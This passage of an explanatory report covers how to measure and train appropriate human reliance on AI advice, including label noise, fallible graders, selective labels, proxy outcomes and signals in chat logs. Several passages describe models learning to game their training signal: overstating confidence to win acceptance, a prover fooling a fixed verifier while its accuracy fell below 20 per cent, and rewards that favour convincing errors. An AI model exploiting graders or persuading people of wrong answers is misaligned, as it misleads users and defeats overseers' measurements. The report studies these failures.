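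A model can learn to express too much or too little confidence if the simulated listener accepts answers more or less readily than real people do. Suppose people accept an answer if it sounds at least 50 per cent likely to be right, but the simulated listener requires 80 per cent. If training rewards the model for getting answers accepted when they are 70 per cent likely to be right, it will learn to make them sound 80 per cent likely, and real people will trust them too much. If the simulated listener is more trusting than people are, the model will learn to hedge too much.

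In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models themselves rely sensibly on imperfect partners. They gave seven models 324 simulated tasks, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do something else. The rules specified the costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best choice for each decision.

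The models made the best choice in 80.9 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 99.0 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) of decisions. One of their most common faults was paying for unnecessary checks. In 32 tasks where checking first was not worth the price, Claude Sonnet 5 checked 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary checks could not have improved any later decision. Some models also responded to evidence in the right direction but too strongly, for example by buying the most expensive protection after a partner failed when a cheaper kind would have been better.

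The choice of model could therefore greatly affect how a simulated listener behaves. But Chu and Huang compared the models with an ideal decision-maker, not with people. A model that made the best choice 99 per cent of the time could be a poor stand-in for users who are swayed by long explanations and a confident tone. The tasks also stated how reliable each partner was likely to be, so they didn't test whether a model would react as people do to persuasive writing.

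Wang and Hu provide more direct evidence, since even their best simulated users relied on an AI at noticeably different rates from real people. Until simulations come closer, a developer would need to keep checking them against real people throughout training, because a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the simulated listener that its earlier responses never revealed. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing a fixed verifier, they could push the prover's accuracy below 20 per cent while the verifier's scores kept rising. Repeatedly retraining the verifier made this harder.

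### An answer key in every experiment

All four methods depend on case-level labels. The right answers came from TriviaQA for *LACIE* and linguistic calibration, from HotpotQA and collections of mathematics problems for RLCR, and from school mathematics problems for the prover-verifier game. A program could check each response against these answers, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could label 100,000 responses before training began. Kirchner and colleagues say their method requires known answers, and expect it to be less useful where these are too difficult or expensive to collect.

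The simulated listeners also had no answer of their own. The researchers removed the answer from the text, told the listener to ignore its knowledge, or used a verifier too weak to solve the problems reliably. This makes it easier to train a model to inform people who know nothing about a question, but it leaves out people who start with a view. As a result, none of these experiments rewarded a model for correcting someone's mistake or for not changing a correct answer. To reward either, a developer would need a simulated listener that gives an initial answer, makes the mistakes people make, and abandons its answer about as readily as they do.

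## When the right answer is missing, late or mistaken

The experiments that trained models on a listener's belief all used questions with known answers. For most of what people ask a chatbot, developers have to get labels from other sources, such as experts, other AI models or eventual outcomes. Labels from all of these sources are sometimes wrong, as are answer keys.

### Answer keys that experts had checked

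FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains and uses to test AI models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. That figure covers 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

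Benchmarks can be flawed even for computer programs, which look easier to grade because a developer can run tests on them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each of which three software engineers had independently reviewed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

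The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description doesn't mention, so valid repairs failed. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for behaviour the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two other faults.

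OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 34.1 per cent broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

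Many such errors were copied from older benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that these mistakes, sometimes repeated across many variants of a question, had carried over into newer benchmarks because nobody had rechecked the original label. It also found questions with no single best answer, which rechecking would not fix.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The flawed problems the audit found make up about 16 per cent of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If a strong model keeps failing a problem, either the problem is hard or the label is wrong, and the second explanation becomes more likely as models improve.

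### The arithmetic of label noise

Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and a grader mislabels 10 per cent of its answers at random. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right, and the grader marks 90 of those as wrong. The other 100 are wrong, and the grader correctly marks 90 of those as wrong. Half of the answers labelled wrong are therefore right. The same thing happens if the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and the grader errs 1 per cent of the time. In general, if the AI's accuracy is $a$ and the grader's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the share of "wrong" labels that belong to right answers is

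$$\frac{a\varepsilon}{a\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This matters a great deal for any measure of how well people reject wrong advice. The person in the worked example accepts 85 per cent of right answers and rejects 50 per cent of wrong ones. The table shows the rejection rate a researcher would measure if this person's behaviour stayed the same but the AI and the grader changed.

| AI's accuracy | Grader's error rate | "Wrong" labels on right answers | Measured rejection rate (true rate 50%) |
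|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 31% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 10% | 92% | 18% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% | 47% |

In the first three rows, the person appears to become more gullible as the AI improves. Someone who accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one would score even lower in the third row, with a measured rejection rate of 8 per cent. For the measure to stay as accurate, the grader's error rate has to fall about as fast as the AI's. A developer who knows the grader's error rate can correct the average, but still won't know which labels are wrong.

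Training tolerates random errors better than measurement does. The reward from the last section gives 1 for an accepted right answer, $-c$ for an accepted wrong one and 0 for any rejected answer. With a 10 per cent error rate and $c = 1$, an accepted right answer earns 0.8 on average and an accepted wrong one −0.8. The signal is weaker, but it still rewards the model for accepted right answers and penalizes it for accepted wrong ones.

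That stops being true when the penalty is large. An accepted right answer earns $(1-\varepsilon) - c\varepsilon$ on average, which is negative if $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent and $c$ is more than 9. A developer who considered over-reliance ten times as harmful as a useful answer is beneficial would then train the model to make people doubt everything it said, even when it was right. High-stakes uses, where a large $c$ makes most sense, therefore need the most accurate labels.

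Errors that lean in one direction also do more damage than random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studied a model that learns to choose the right option for a message. It estimates that random mistakes in 3.5 per cent of the training labels would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The same number of mistakes would lower it by 1.3 points if they all favoured the option most easily confused with the right one.

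### Graders who fall for the same mistakes

Grading errors do the most damage when they favour whatever persuades the user. In the worked example, the person accepts 68 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so with perfect labels and $c = 1$ the AI earns 68 − 10 = 58. If the grader makes random mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the AI earns about 46, and accepted wrong answers still carry a penalty on average.

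Now suppose the grader also makes 10 mistakes in 100, but on exactly the 10 wrong answers that convinced the person. The AI's reward is 68 + 10 = 78, the number of answers the person accepted. The grader is right 90 per cent of the time, but the reward is identical to approval. Training would then encourage convincing errors, as it did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Language models are the cheapest graders, and they work well when they have a short correct answer to compare with. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model graded responses to factual questions against the accepted answers, and a person graded a sample of the same responses. The two agreed on 98 to 100 per cent of the sample, depending on the type of question.

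Longer answers are harder to grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions by comparing them with official answers, and two of the researchers also graded GPT-4o's answers.

| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Model grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader agreed with people 88.3 per cent of the time, but 28 per cent of the answers it marked wrong were right. It often marked these answers wrong because they left out some detail. Anyone who sensibly accepted one of them would count as over-relying. A model trained on the grader's labels would probably learn to write longer answers, which people tend to trust more.

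Grading becomes less reliable as problems get harder. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared two model graders, Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Omni-Judge came with the original problem set. The graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of those cases. In 14, the problem or its official answer was flawed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 per cent of the rest, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. The gap between the graders was widest on the hardest problems, and the choice of grader changed which of five AI models ranked first.

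The mathematicians needed help to settle whether one of GPT-5's formulas matched the official answer, so they consulted several AI models, including GPT-5 itself. If experts increasingly need AI to check AI, their labels may no longer be independent of the system they are grading.

An answer key does not guarantee good labels either. One official answer in the mathematics set listed only four of the possible solutions, and GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's complete answer wrong because its instructions were to treat the official answer as correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deliberately swapped reference answers for false ones and found the opposite fault. Graders often ignored the reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Such a grader might catch a mistake in the key, but it would also overrule a correct key whenever what it had learned was wrong.

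Graders without an answer key tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how leading models and experts marked people's mathematical reasoning. The models gave too many marks to solutions that looked plausible or reached the right result. In two of the cases the paper discusses, the model identified the student's main error and still scored the solution too high.

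Asking for more opinions removes only the errors that the graders don't share. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven openly available models judge 250 answers repeatedly and found that repeated judgements of the same answer were strongly correlated, so ten votes from one model can amount to little more than one. Human mistakes cluster too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that labelling errors depend in predictable ways on the item, the person and the setting.

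A developer's best protection is a grader whose weaknesses differ from the user's, such as an expert who has hours instead of minutes to check an answer, or someone who looks up every citation. The developer can also focus this expensive grading on answers that users accepted. In the worked example, about one accepted answer in eight is wrong, so carefully checking 100 of them would find about 13 mistakes that convinced users.

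### Outcomes that come late or only for some decisions

Some questions have no known answer at first, but events eventually settle them. A borrower repays or defaults, and a released defendant is or isn't arrested again. The first difficulty is the wait, since American courts often track re-arrest over two years. A developer who updated a model every month would have released 24 new versions by the time the first outcomes were known, and those outcomes would only help measure how people responded to a model no longer in use.

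Some decisions prevent the outcome from ever appearing, so a longer wait would not help. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company on whether AI could improve its lending. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved an application that the AI would have refused, but if the officer had refused one that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this problem its name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

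It can make relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) meaningless. Suppose an officer makes an initial decision, sees the AI's recommendation and decides again. There are two kinds of disagreement:

- The officer first wants to refuse, and the AI recommends approval. The outcome appears only if the officer switches. Every repaid loan then counts as right advice accepted, and every default as a right decision abandoned. RAIR is 100 per cent and RSR is 0.
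- The officer first wants to approve, and the AI recommends refusal. The outcome appears only if the officer ignores the AI, so RAIR is 0 and RSR is 100 per cent.

These figures would be the same for a very good officer and a very bad one. A researcher who pooled the two kinds would mostly measure how common each was.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose applications reach loan officers at random, and one officer approves 80 in 100 while another approves 60. The researcher takes the lenient officer's 80 loans, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 that the AI rates riskiest. The researcher then compares the number of defaults among the remaining 60 with the number among the stricter officer's 60. This compares the AI with people but does not show how well people use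 its advice.

A randomised trial can show that. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe a design in which chance determines whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. Imagine two random groups of 1,000 loan applicants:

| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without the AI | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Officers with the AI | 650 | 588 | 62 |

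Nobody knows how many applicants in each group of 1,000 would have repaid if everyone had received a loan, but this number, $G$, should be about the same in both groups because they are random. Officers without the AI turned away $G - 540$ good applicants, and officers with it turned away $G - 588$. $G$ cancels when we subtract, so the AI's advice led officers to approve 48 more good applicants and two more who defaulted. The calculation assumes that the AI's involvement in the decision doesn't itself affect whether an applicant who gets a loan repays it.

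Ben-Michael and Greiner applied the method to a real trial in which a judge saw risk scores for some defendants and not for others. The scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Like the control-group estimates of RAIR and RSR, the result is an average, so it can't be used to label a single response.

### Measurable stand-ins

When the outcome that matters can't be observed or takes a long time to appear, organisations often record a proxy instead. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples: health systems have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need, courts use re-arrest for reoffending, and employers use managers' reviews for job performance.

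The cost of care can be a poor label for medical need, because a patient who struggles to get appointments will cost less than an equally ill patient who doesn't. Guerdan and colleagues cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues in which this kind of label led to racial disparities in access to health resources. Suppose an AI trained to predict cost advises that the patient who struggles to get appointments needs no extra help, and a physician overrules it because the patient is plainly ill. A metric that treats cost as the right answer would count the AI as correct and the physician as under-relying on it.

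A decision can also change the outcome used to judge it. If an AI warns that a patient is likely to deteriorate, and the physician responds with a treatment that works, the patient stays well. In the record, the warning then looks like a false alarm, and the physician looks wrong to have believed it. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect, one of five sources of bias they identify. The others are selective labels, errors in measuring the outcome, past decisions that favoured some groups, and hidden factors that influenced both the decision and the result.

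Most laboratory experiments avoid all but measurement errors because participants judge facts that no decision can alter, such as the nutritional content of a meal. This makes reliance easy to score, but a measure's success in the laboratory is weak evidence that it would work in a hospital or a court.

The Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and colleagues, helps developers notice when a recorded label is a poor stand-in for what they care about. They imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what would still worry them. For example, the patient who can't get appointments would still go without help even if a model predicted cost perfectly. Developers can also check one stand-in against others. A model trained to predict one measure of reoffending, for example, should predict other measures of it reasonably well. If it doesn't, at least one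 of the measures is probably measuring something else.

### What conversation records leave out

Companies that run chatbots have huge numbers of conversations, but the transcripts rarely contain what a measure of reliance requires. They usually lack the user's initial answer, and they usually lack the final decision too, because people act after the conversation ends, when they send the email or take the pill. The company may never learn the outcome. Many replies are also partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so even a complete record might not support a simple label.

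Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections and included ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. A language model sorted each message into one of four categories:

- Accepting, when the user carries on without questioning the answer.
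- Checking, when the user asks for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?").
- Challenging, when the user disputes the answer or offers a different one.
- Not qualifying, when the answer contained nothing to check or the message didn't engage with it.

In the 368,644 qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7 per cent of the time. They had little to check, since about 32 per cent of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent included a web address. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users checked it slightly more often than they challenged it.

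The study has no labels for whether the answers were correct, so 28.7 per cent could be too much scrutiny or too little. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, as in the worked example, users might have questioned all of the wrong answers or none of them. The study also counts carrying on as "accepting" an answer, though the user may have discarded it without saying so or checked it on another website. The analysis leaves out answers that received no reply. These include the last answer in many conversations, which is often the one a person uses.

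The model's labels are somewhat uncertain. One person reviewed 200 messages labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89 per cent of the checking labels and 92 per cent of the challenging labels. Nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed, or whether two reviewers would have agreed on the labels.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead created the missing labels by planting plausible errors in GPT-4's answers. They had 77 people, mostly students, use the model to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip, then counted how many of the errors ended up in each person's final work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

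A program then grouped similar sequences of actions, which revealed five patterns related to over-reliance. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let more through tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and keep returning to the model's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked the model follow-up questions, then accepted the error anyway. Under Biswas and Lin's scheme, those questions could count as checking. But asking the model that made the mistake is weak protection, and a developer who counted such questions as healthy scepticism would sometimes mistake over-reliance for it.

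These signs come from one experiment with young participants, a time limit and deliberate errors in every task. Copying a whole answer is a mistake when the answer contains a planted error, but it saves time when the answer is right. If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, nearly all copied answers will be correct, and alarms triggered by copying would mostly be false. The signs would be even less reliable as a training reward, because a model trained to reduce copying could make its answers awkward to copy.

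Reports of harm are another possible source. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI went wrong, for signs of over-reliance. They used three language models as graders and counted a case only if all three agreed. Such reports can show what serious over-reliance looks like, but they also suffer from selective labels. People report a fabricated court citation when a judge notices it, but not the mistakes that nobody caught or the good advice that somebody ignored.
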